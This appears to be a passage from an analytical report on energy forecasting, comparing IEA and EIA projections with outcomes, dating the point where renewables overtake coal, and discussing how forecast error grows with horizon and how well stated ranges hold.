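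Cheap batteries are a more gradual break from past conditions. Fulghum and colleagues report that battery costs fell by 20% in 2024 and a further 45% in 2025. Most of the national slowdowns in PROLONG's data happened before batteries were this cheap. If those countries slowed because their grids couldn't absorb more midday power, their histories will understate how much solar can now grow. If the main causes were local opposition and the end of subsidies, batteries will make less difference. The national growth curves can't separate these causes because they show only the combined effect.

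### A rival forecast from other technologies

In the thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) also learns from completed histories, but of other technologies instead of other countries. Wagenvoort compiles 120 growth records and finds that growth typically takes longer to slow down than to speed up. An asymmetric S-curve fits the records better than the logistic. Wagenvoort uses these patterns to forecast wind and solar, and reports that the method's probability ranges performed well in tests on past data.

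The two methods give very different results for 2050. To compare them, the table converts PROLONG's shares into generation by assuming electricity demand grows 2.8% a year, to about 63,000 TWh.

| Generation in 2050 (TWh) | PROLONG | Wagenvoort |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, median | about 13,000 | about 80,000 |
| Solar, 90% range | 6,000–29,000 | 13,000–470,000 |
| Wind, median | about 16,000 (onshore only) | about 5,000 |
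| Wind, 90% range | 10,000–30,000 (onshore only) | 4,000–17,000 |

Wagenvoort's median for solar is six times PROLONG's and exceeds the assumed total demand for electricity, so reaching it would require electricity to replace most other uses of energy. For wind, PROLONG's median is more than three times Wagenvoort's. Wagenvoort's wind figure looks too low, because repeating 2025's weak increase every year would take wind past 5,000 TWh by about 2037. PROLONG projects more wind than solar, while Wagenvoort projects far more solar than wind. Solar was only narrowly ahead of wind in 2025, but its output grew three times as much that year.

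## Predicted dates for renewables overtaking coal

The IEA has published projected dates for renewables overtaking coal since at least 2014. Renewables drew level with coal in world electricity in 2025, which shows how far off each date was.

### The arithmetic of a crossover date

Let g be coal's share minus the renewable share, in percentage points, and v the number of points by which this gap shrinks each year. On a straight line, renewables overtake coal after g/v years. Now suppose a projection still has coal e points ahead at the moment when renewables actually overtake it. The projection needs another e/v years to close that gap, so

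error in the date ≈ e/v

If the gap between coal's share and renewables' share is closing by 2 percentage points a year, overestimating the gap by 4 points makes the predicted crossover date two years too late. At 0.2 points a year, the same error makes it 20 years too late. A slow crossover is therefore hard to date even if both projected shares are nearly right.

The speed v is the sum of renewables' gain and coal's loss. According to Ember's figures, renewables gained 1.08 points a year between 2015 and 2025 and coal lost 0.57, so the gap closed by 1.65 points a year and a one-point error shifted the predicted date by about seven months. The gap was closing faster by 2025, when solar and wind output rose by 841 TWh and coal fell by 63 TWh, narrowing the gap by about 900 TWh, or nearly 3 points. At that speed, a one-point error shifts the date by only about four months.

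Over a long horizon, most of the error in a projection comes from misjudging how fast the gap between renewables and coal closes. If the projected gap closes half a percentage point a year too slowly, the projection will be off by five points after ten years.

Both shares are fractions of the same total, so renewables overtake coal in share when they overtake it in output. Total demand affects the date only by changing those outputs. If demand grows faster than expected, coal plants usually supply part of the extra electricity, which delays the crossover. Demand has a much more direct effect on when a source reaches a fixed share, such as half of supply.

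### The IEA's dates from 2014 to 2026

The 2014 *World Energy Outlook* projected that renewables would become the largest source of electricity by 2035, according to PV Tech's *Solar and wind to help renewables to world energy top slot* (2014). The 2015 edition moved the date to the early 2030s. Both dates come from the central New Policies Scenario.

The later dates come from the IEA's shorter-range forecasts. At the end of 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed many governments to support renewables more strongly, the IEA raised its five-year forecast for new renewable capacity by almost 30%. *Energy security concerns and new policies lead to largest ever upward revision*, a summary of the IEA's *Renewables 2022* report, predicts that renewables will pass coal by early 2025. In *Renewables will be world's top electricity source within three years*, Evans (2023) calculated from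 data in the IEA's electricity report, published two months later, that renewables would also be ahead of coal in 2025.

By July 2025 the IEA was less definite. Evans reported that it expected renewables to overtake coal in 2025 or "by 2026 at the latest", depending on how the weather affected wind and hydropower. A year later, the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026) gave the date as 2026.

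Ember's data put the crossing in 2025, so the table gives the error for both years.

| IEA publication | Predicted crossing | Horizon | Error if the true year is 2025 | Error if it is 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *World Energy Outlook*, 2014 | 2035 | 21 years | 10 years too late | 9 years too late |
| *World Energy Outlook*, 2015 | Early 2030s | 16–18 years | 6–8 years too late | 5–7 years too late |
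| *Renewables 2022* | Early 2025 | Just over 2 years | None | 1 year too early |
| Electricity report, February 2023 | 2025 | 2 years | None | 1 year too early |
| Mid-year update, July 2025 | 2025 or 2026 | Up to 1 year | None | None |
| Mid-year update, July 2026 | 2026 | Under 1 year | 1 year too late | None |

The executive summary of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2015* (2015) gives enough detail to apply the formula. It projects that coal's share will fall from 41% to 30% by 2040, while renewables other than hydropower gain about as much and hydropower roughly keeps its share. Renewables start at 23% in 2015, 18 points behind coal. If both shares change in a straight line, the gap narrows by about 0.9 points a year, to 9 points in 2025, and closes in about 2035.

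The IEA's own date was a few years earlier. But the gap between the shares of renewables and coal closes so slowly that an error of one percentage point moves the crossing by more than a year. Shares rounded to whole numbers therefore can't give a precise date.

### Why Ember and the IEA give different years

Ember estimates that renewables supplied 33.8% of global electricity in 2025 and coal 33.0%, a lead of 254 TWh for renewables. The IEA's annual review, published the same week as Ember's figures, put both at about 34%, with coal very slightly ahead, according to Axios' *Solar power drives a renewables inflection point* (2026). In July the IEA gave the renewable share as 33% and described 2025 as a year of near parity.

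The two organizations agree closely on what changed during the year. Ember reports that demand grew by 849 TWh and coal output fell by 0.6%, while the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that generation grew by over 850 TWh and coal fell by about 0.5%. They also agree on solar, which Ember puts at 2,778 TWh and the IEA at around 2,800 TWh, as pv magazine reports. Wind can't explain the difference either, because the IEA doesn't expect solar to pass wind until 2026 and so must count at least as much wind power as Ember does. The remaining possible sources of the difference are the levels of coal, hydropower and bioenergy.

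If Ember's coal figure were 1.2% too low and its renewable figure 1.2% too high, coal would have been level with renewables in 2025. Statistical conventions can easily produce differences of that size. A coal plant uses several percent of its output to run its own pumps, fans and mills, while a solar farm uses very little, so a dataset that measures output before this use favours coal. If coal plants used 5% of their output this way, the total would be about 520 TWh, twice renewables' lead in Ember's data. Conventions also differ for plants that burn wood alongside coal, and for waste, only part of which counts as renewable. It is uncertain which of these differences matters most.

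The disagreement amounts to only about four months. By Ember's figures, coal generated about 650 TWh more than renewables in 2024 and 254 TWh less in 2025. A straight line between the middles of those two years puts the crossover in about March 2025, which makes the *Renewables 2022* date almost exactly right. Shifting the gap one percentage point in coal's favour, roughly the difference between the datasets, delays the crossover to about July. The disagreement looks like a year when only annual totals are compared.

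The IEA's data will very likely show renewables overtaking coal in 2026, as the agency predicts. It expects renewable output to grow by more than 8% that year. To stay ahead, coal output would have to grow nearly as fast, by about 840 TWh, which is almost as much as total world electricity demand grew in 2025. Disrupted gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz have led several Asian and European countries to burn more coal this year, and the IEA warns that a strong El Niño could reduce hydropower, but neither effect seems nearly large enough to keep coal ahead.

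### Solar's part in the ten-year error

The output figures show which curve was wrong in the long-range projections. The 2015 figures for coal and renewables are approximate because they are calculated from Ember's shares and growth rates.

| Generation (TWh) | 2015 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All renewables | about 5,530 | 10,730 | +5,200 |
| Solar alone | 256 | 2,778 | +2,522 |
| Coal | about 9,300 | 10,476 | +1,180 |
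| Coal's lead over renewables | about 3,770 | −254 | −4,020 |

The 2015 outlook was about right on coal. It projected that renewable output would rise by 8,300 TWh by 2040, a little over half of the total increase. Total generation would then be roughly 40,000 TWh in 2040, with 12,000 TWh from coal. Coal output would therefore rise by about 110 TWh a year, and it has actually risen by nearly 120 TWh a year.

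Even so, coal's *share* fell faster than projected, by 0.57 percentage points a year instead of 0.44, because total demand grew by about 775 TWh a year instead of the roughly 640 TWh that the outlook implied. Coal plants generated slightly more electricity than the IEA had projected, though a reader who looked only at the shares might conclude that it had underestimated coal's decline.

The large error was in renewables, which grew by 520 TWh a year instead of about 330. The error in solar alone can account for the late date. The 2014 outlook projected 930 GW of solar in 2040, PV Tech reports. Equal yearly additions from 229 GW in 2015 to that level would give about 510 GW in 2025, enough to generate roughly 660 TWh. Actual solar output was about 2,100 TWh higher. Without that extra output, and with everything else unchanged, coal would still have been about 1,870 TWh ahead of renewables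 in 2025. If the gap then kept closing at its average rate over the previous ten years, renewables would overtake coal in about 2035, the date the 2014 outlook gave.

The match is partly luck. Wind also grew much faster than projected, reaching 1,291 GW in 2025, whereas the outlook projected 1,320 GW for 2040. Subtracting wind's excess growth as well would push the date far beyond 2035, so another error must have had the opposite effect. Hydropower is a likely source, since the 2015 outlook expected it to roughly keep its share of electricity, but its output has grown more slowly than total demand.

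### Offsetting errors in the forecasts of 2022 and 2023

The IEA's forecast of February 2023 gave a full breakdown for 2025, which Evans tabulated. Here it is beside Ember's figures:

| | Forecast for 2025 | Outcome (Ember) |
|---|---|---|
| Renewables | 35% | 33.8% |
| Coal | 33% | 33.0% |
| Gas | 21% | 21.8% |
| Nuclear | 10% | 8.9% |
| Growth in total generation since 2022 | 2,493 TWh | about 2,860 TWh |

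This forecast was good, with every share within about a percentage point of the outcome. Renewables were forecast to gain 2,450 TWh in three years and probably came within about 100 TWh of that, although the rounded 2022 share makes the comparison rough. But some of the forecasts behind the renewable total had large errors.

Solar grew much faster than the IEA expected. *Renewables 2022* forecast that the world would add almost 1,500 GW of solar in the six years from 2022 to 2027. According to industry figures, it added about 1,710 GW in the three years from 2023 to 2025. The report also forecast that wind and solar together would supply almost 20% of electricity in 2027. The IEA's 2025 forecast puts that milestone in 2026.

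Hydropower and the smaller renewables did worse. *Renewables 2022* projected a total renewable share of 38% in 2027, which leaves about 18% for hydropower, bioenergy and geothermal energy. They supplied 16.5% in 2025, and their share will probably fall further as demand grows. Drought was part of the problem, and Evans noted that the 2023 forecast counted on hydropower recovering after a dry period. If the world's hydropower plants had generated as much per unit of capacity in 2025 as in 2010, they would have produced about 480 TWh more. At the speed the gap was closing, this extra output would have brought the crossing forward by about half a year, and renewables would probably have been ahead of coal in the IEA's figures for 2025 too.

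Demand also grew faster than forecast. It rose 4.4% in 2024, compared with an average of 2.6% a year from 2015 to 2023, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand to keep growing robustly through 2026 despite economic headwinds* (2025). The difference is about 530 TWh. If coal plants supplied half of it, they generated about 270 TWh more than they otherwise would have, which is close to Ember's figure for the gap between renewables and coal in 2025.

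The IEA underestimated solar and demand and overestimated hydropower, but these errors largely cancelled, so its predicted date was about right. Its latest forecast for renewables' share in 2027 is 37%, only one percentage point below its 2022 forecast, even though solar has grown far more than it expected then.

Revisions can offset each other in the same way. In *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030*, Evans and Viisainen (2024) compared the IEA's 2024 outlook with its 2023 outlook. In its projections for 2030, the IEA had raised solar generation by 1,000 TWh, but also total demand by 1,700 TWh and coal generation by nearly 900 TWh, mainly because of growing industrial activity in China. The projected gap between solar and coal therefore narrowed by only about 100 TWh.

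By the outlook's figures, that gap was closing by roughly 1,000 TWh a year around 2030. Raising the solar projection alone would have brought the crossover forward by about a year, and raising the coal projection alone would have delayed it by almost as much. Together, the two revisions moved it by about five weeks. Someone following only the crossover date would have missed that the outlook now projected considerably more coal use.

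### Crossover dates still to be tested

Forecasters expect several other crossings within the next decade. In the 2024 outlook's Stated Policies Scenario, solar passes gas in 2031 and coal by 2033, which would make it the largest source of electricity. In the outlook published in November 2026, solar passes coal by 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). Fulghum and colleagues expect both solar and wind to pass nuclear power in 2026. Argus Media reports an IEA forecast that renewables and nuclear will supply half of the world's electricity by the end of the decade.

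| Crossing | Predicted date | Source of the date | Remaining gap in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar passes nuclear | 2026 | Fulghum and colleagues | 34 TWh |
| Wind passes nuclear | 2026 | Fulghum and colleagues | 97 TWh |
| Clean electricity passes half | By 2030 | IEA, in Argus Media | 7.4 points |
| Solar passes gas | 2031 | Evans and Viisainen | 4,141 TWh |
| Solar passes coal | By 2033 | Evans and Viisainen | 7,698 TWh |
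| Solar passes coal | By 2035 | Hindustan Times | 7,698 TWh |

Full-year data for 2026 are not out yet, but solar has almost certainly passed nuclear. In July the IEA forecast that solar output would rise by around 600 TWh in 2026, which would put it about 20% above nuclear's 2025 level. Wind is less certain to pass nuclear, because it has to gain 97 TWh more than nuclear does. If nuclear output grows by 3%, or 84 TWh, wind will have to grow by 181 TWh, almost as much as the 205 TWh it gained in 2025.

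Evans and Viisainen also predict that solar will pass hydropower in 2026. This won't happen, because solar would have to grow by about 1,660 TWh in a single year. The date doesn't fit well with the outlook's figures, in which solar output quadruples between 2023 and 2030. Steady growth at that rate would bring solar to about 3,000 TWh in 2026, well short of hydropower's 4,437 TWh, and to hydropower's level in about 2028. Adding 600 TWh a year to solar's actual 2025 output also has it reaching that level in about 2028.

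The date when solar overtakes coal depends as much on coal as on solar. If solar keeps adding 636 TWh a year, as it did in 2025, and coal output stays at its present level, solar overtakes coal in 2037. In the 2024 outlook, coal generation falls by 13% by 2030 and 34% by 2035. If coal follows roughly that path from its present level, solar overtakes it in 2033 with the same annual additions.

Faster solar growth could produce nearly the same date without any fall in coal. If solar grew by 20% a year and coal stayed flat, solar would pass it in 2032. The IEA could therefore be right about 2033 but badly wrong about how much coal the world burns. There are already signs of error in the coal projections, since the 2025 outlook raised its near-term projection of coal use by around 6%, as Evans reported.

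The date when clean electricity passes half of supply depends partly on how fast demand grows. Clean output rose by 887 TWh in 2025. Suppose it rises by 950 TWh a year from now on. If demand grows by 2.8% a year, as it did in 2025 by Ember's count, clean electricity reaches half of supply in 2030, in line with the IEA's forecast. But the IEA now expects demand to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. If demand kept growing by 3.7% a year, clean electricity would not reach half until about 2034 with the same annual additions.

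## How error grows with horizon, and whether stated ranges hold

The IEA's forecast that renewables would pass coal in 2025 was about right, but one accurate date is little evidence of how reliable the next will be. Judging a forecaster requires many projections scored the same way. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, has one of the longest records. Its *Annual Energy Outlook* goes back to 1979, and the agency regularly compares its old projections with what happened.

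### Measures of error

The basic measure of accuracy is the percentage error, which is the projection minus the outcome, divided by the outcome. Averaging the absolute errors shows how large they typically are, and counting how many projections were too high shows whether they tend to be too high or too low. Doing both separately for each horizon shows how accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens.

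Percentage errors can make underestimates look too small, because a projection can never be more than 100% too low but can be too high by any amount. In 2007 the EIA projected that the US would generate 3.5 TWh from solar and 2,554 TWh from coal in 2021. The actual figures were 164 and 899 TWh. The solar projection was too low by a factor of 47 and the coal projection was too high by a factor of less than three, yet the percentage error is −98% for solar and +184% for coal. Taking the natural logarithm of projection divided by outcome corrects this, giving −3.85 for solar and +1.04 for coal.

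A projection's error should also be compared with the error from the simplest alternative, a forecast of no change. The 2007 outlook put electricity sales in 2021 21% too high, while assuming that sales would stay at their 2006 level would have been only 3% too low. But a no-change forecast isn't always more accurate. The 1996 outlook put 2015 sales 4% too high, while the 1995 level was 19% too low.

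For a range, the obvious check is how often outcomes fall inside it. That check alone would reward absurdly wide ranges, so statisticians often use the continuous ranked probability score, which also penalizes width. When a forecaster gives several equally likely values, the score is their average distance from the outcome, minus half the average distance between two values drawn at random (which can be the same value twice). Lower is better, and for a single value the score is just the size of the error. The table applies this to three forecasts, in percent above or below a central projection:

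| Values given | Score if the outcome is 0% | Score if the outcome is +20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% only | 0 | 20 |
| −10%, 0%, +10% | 2.2 | 15.6 |
| −20%, 0%, +20% | 4.4 | 11.1 |

The widest forecast does best when the central projection is wrong and worst when it is right.

### One projection, three verdicts

The verdict also depends on which quantity is scored. Suppose an analyst in 2015 projected a country's electricity system in 2025, with solar drawing level with coal that year:

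| | Projected for 2025 | Outcome in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar capacity | 200 GW | 300 GW |
| Solar generation | 300 TWh | 360 TWh |
| Total generation | 2,000 TWh | 2,400 TWh |
| Coal generation | 300 TWh | 480 TWh |

The projection correctly put solar's share at 15%, but its capacity figure was a third too low. It also expected solar to overtake coal too early, as solar is still 120 TWh behind. If solar gains 40 TWh a year and coal stays flat, solar will overtake coal in 2028, three years later than projected. The country built more panels than expected, but each generated less, and coal met part of the extra demand.

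The EIA's 2016 outlook correctly projected that wind would pass hydropower in the US in 2019. It also projected that wind and solar together would equal 14.2% of electricity sales in 2021, close to the actual 14.3%. But the combined figure was close because two errors offset each other. The projection for wind in 2021 was 14% too high and the one for solar was 30% too low. The coal projection for that year was 50% too high.

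### The EIA's record by quantity and horizon

The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) scores the central projection, called the Reference case, in every outlook since 1994. Its scores for generation by source start with the 2007 outlook.

| Quantity | Average size of error | Projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% |
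| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16% |
| Crude oil price | 45.6% | 33% |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 20% |
| Coal generation | 48.8% | 98% |

As with the IEA's outlooks, the projected totals were much more accurate than the projected mix. Part of the bias is deliberate. The Reference case assumes that current laws do not change and that tax credits end on schedule, but Congress extended the credits for wind and solar several times. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) lists these extensions, falling costs and state mandates among the reasons its projections for renewables were too low.

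The 2022 review also reports the standard deviation of the errors at each horizon, a measure of how widely they scatter around their own average:

| Spread of errors | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | 2.3% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| Electricity sales | 1.6% | 4.6% | 8.6% | 11.8% |
| Coal consumption | 5.3% | 21.4% | 41.3% | 60.0% |
| Solar generation | 12.3% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |

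For electricity sales, the spread grows almost in proportion to the horizon, as one would expect if the main error is in the growth rate and repeats every year.

Solar projections were on average 54% too low after five years and 88% too low after ten. Only two reached the 14-year horizon, and both were 97% too low, so the spread of their errors was close to zero. Because the long projections all failed in the same way, solar seems to become easier to predict at longer horizons.

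The error in a single projection doesn't always grow with the horizon. The 1996 outlook underestimated electricity sales for 2000 by 8.3% but overestimated them for 2012 by only 0.7%, because demand first grew faster than projected and then stalled.

### Forecasts for 2000 and 2020

Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, looked at US forecasts with horizons of two decades or more. Forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s liked to end their projections in 2000, when the country in fact used 103 exajoules of primary energy. A government review had compiled dozens of these forecasts, and the actual figure was at the very bottom of their range. The paper discusses several in detail:

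| Forecast | Made in | Projected for 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future (medium case) | 1963 | 141 | +37% |
| Dupree and West, US government | 1972 | 201 | +95% |
| Revised government forecast | 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | +63% |

The oldest forecast was the closest of the four. It had also been about right for 1980, but only because energy use grew faster than projected in the 1960s and more slowly after the 1973 oil embargo.

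In 1979, Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson forecast energy use in 2000. They assumed oil and electricity prices close to the actual ones, but their model still overestimated energy use by more than 60%. Later researchers found that such models gave the right total only when given prices several times higher than the real ones. The error therefore came from how the models linked prices to energy use, rather than from the price forecasts.

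Amory Lovins, whose 1976 figure for renewables was far too high, got the total almost exactly right.

Forecasts of the renewable share of US electricity in 2020 also failed to improve steadily as the date approached. Winters, in *Missing the Mark on Renewables*, collected five of them from the EIA's outlooks:

| Made in | Renewable share in 2020 | Points too low | Share without hydropower | Points too low |
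|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 14.4% | 5.3 | 8.8% | 3.4 |
| 2001 | 8.1% | 11.6 | 2.8% | 9.4 |
| 2005 | 8.5% | 11.2 | 2.3% | 9.9 |
| 2010 | 15.1% | 4.6 | 8.0% | 4.2 |
| 2015 | 15.6% | 4.1 | 8.3% | 3.9 |
| Actual | 19.7% | – | 12.2% | – |

The 1979 forecast was 5.3 points too low after 41 years, while the 2001 forecast was 11.6 points too low after 19. Excluding hydropower, the 1979 forecast was the most accurate of the five, even though one of the others looked only five years ahead. This is poor evidence that forecasters in 1979 understood renewables better, because they were writing during an oil crisis, when hopes for alternatives were high. Those hopes may have had nothing to do with the cheap turbines and panels that came later. The forecasts of 2001 and 2005 probably reflect two decades in which renewables other than hydropower had grown little.

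### Ranges built from past errors

If a forecaster's errors are roughly stable over time, they can be used to put a range around the next projection. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested this idea on 18 quantities in the EIA's outlooks, including prices, production and consumption. Their simplest method has three steps:

1. Collect the errors of all past outlooks at a given horizon, such as five years.
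2. Calculate their standard deviation.
3. Centre a normal distribution with that standard deviation on the new projection, and repeat for every other horizon.

For US petroleum consumption, the standard deviation of projection errors was 7% at five years and 14% at twelve. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within one standard deviation of the projection. Errors in oil price projections were measured in logarithms, so the equivalent range at five years runs from the projection divided by 1.7 to the projection multiplied by 1.7.

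Kaack and colleagues developed the ranges on data up to 2002 and tested them on 11 outlooks published between 2003 and 2014. They compared the ranges with the span between the highest and lowest scenarios in each outlook, which contained only 14% of the outcomes on average. The ranges based on past errors scored significantly better than the scenarios for all 18 quantities.

Each of the EIA's alternative cases changes only one or a few assumptions, and the agency attaches no probability to them. But it presents them as a way of addressing uncertainty, and readers can easily take the highest and lowest as limits. According to the agency's 2026 review, gas production in some years exceeded even the projection from the case that assumed unusually plentiful oil and gas.

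Assuming no change was more accurate than the central projections for 10 of the 18 quantities in the test, though Kaack and colleagues think this was probably specific to that decade, when several trends flattened. Correcting the projections for their past bias improved them for only two quantities.

These ranges scored better than the scenarios, but the scores don't show that a stated two-thirds range holds two-thirds of the time. The EIA's figures for electricity sales allow a rough check. The outlooks from 1994 to 2003 had five-year errors with a standard deviation of 4.6%. About six of the nine outlooks from 2009 to 2017 should have had errors within that margin, and eight did. However, all nine were too high, so the ranges were wide enough but centred too high.

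For solar, which was not among the 18 quantities, the same method would have failed badly. The standard deviation of ten-year errors is 6%, which gives a 95% range from 11% below the projection to 13% above it. Actual outcomes were between five and twenty times the projections. The range missed them because a standard deviation measures scatter around the average error, so it leaves out any error that all the projections share.

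Correcting for past bias doesn't reliably solve this, because forecasters learn. The EIA substantially changed how it models renewables from 2015. Its 2018 outlook projected 159 TWh of solar generation for 2021, only 3% below the outcome of 164 TWh. The outlooks of 2007 to 2013 had been 44% too low on average at the same horizon. Correcting the 2018 projection for that average error would have raised it to about 283 TWh, which is 73% too high.

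### Why these records are weaker than they look

A long forecasting record contains fewer independent tests than forecasts. Dozens of forecasts of energy use in 2000 were wrong, but they were all tested against the same outcome, and they missed it largely because of the same response to the oil shocks. Annual outlooks also overlap, since each starts from nearly the same data and model as the last. In the EIA's review, the first six outlooks were all too low on electricity sales five years ahead and the next 18 were all too high, which is closer to two independent observations than to 24. Kaack and colleagues treated their scores as independent when they tested for significance, so their stated confidence of 95% is probably too high. At the nine-year horizon, they had only five outcomes per quantity.

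People also choose which forecasts to remember. Craig and colleagues picked the Hudson and Jorgenson forecast because its authors were prominent. They also cite George Westinghouse's 1893 view that trains would probably never exceed 30 miles per hour. Such stories show that experts can be badly wrong, but not how often. The government's compilation is better evidence because it includes forecasts that nobody found embarrassing at the time. Scoring every edition of an outlook is better still, although someone has to decide which quantities to score, and the EIA added wind and solar generation to its reviews only in 2022.

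Another problem is hindsight. Kaack and colleagues found that a straight line through the last seven years of data beat the EIA's forecasts significantly for eight quantities. But they had tried windows of five to ten years and kept the one that worked best in the test period. PROLONG's developers chose among its versions in much the same way.

Finally, a projection can change the outcome it describes. In the 1970s the California Energy Commission argued that electricity demand would slow, partly because nearly every home in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning. The analysis contributed to state and later federal laws that reduced demand further and led to the cancellation of planned power plants. The forecast was correct, but partly because it had influenced policy. Conversely, a projection of soaring energy use will look wrong in retrospect if it persuades a government to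 promote efficiency.

### Whether long-range forecasts are worth making

Some critics conclude that long-range energy forecasting is hopeless in principle. Craig and colleagues take this argument from James Hodges and James Dewar of the RAND Corporation, who set out conditions for having high confidence in a model. Two of these are that the system keeps the same structure over time and that it behaves the same way when conditions outside the model change. Energy systems, unlike satellite orbits, don't meet these conditions, because people invent things, change laws and respond to shocks. So a model that fits past data well can still forecast badly, as happened with the 1970s substitution forecasts when a pattern that had lasted for decades broke down.

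Even with more data or better computers, long-range forecasts would still miss unexpected events. In 1978 the political scientist William Ascher expected short-term forecasts to improve but thought long-term ones unlikely to, because society changes too quickly and unexpectedly. Planners at Shell prepared for an oil shock before 1973, but they could not have known whether or when it would happen.

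This is a strong argument against precise long-range numbers, but its supporters sometimes overstate it. Paltsev found that the IEA's 1994 projection of world energy demand in 2010 was only 10% off, despite China's boom, a large rise in oil prices and the 2008 recession. The structure of the energy system had changed, but total demand moved slowly enough that the projection remained useful.

Forecasters can build ranges from past errors without foreseeing shocks. They need only assume that future surprises will be about as large as past ones. For someone deciding how much spare capacity to build, knowing that ten-year projections of electricity sales typically miss by 8% or 9% is more useful than a single projection, or a set of scenarios that usually fails to contain the outcome.

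This defence works for about a decade. Kaack and colleagues had 31 past errors for horizons of up to three years and 19 at twelve years, but only one at 21 years. An analyst projecting 2050 today has almost no past errors from which to build a range, and so has to assume how error grows beyond the tested horizons. Craig and colleagues therefore think long-range forecasts can still be useful for exploring what might happen, and they advise planners to choose strategies that work reasonably well across many outcomes.
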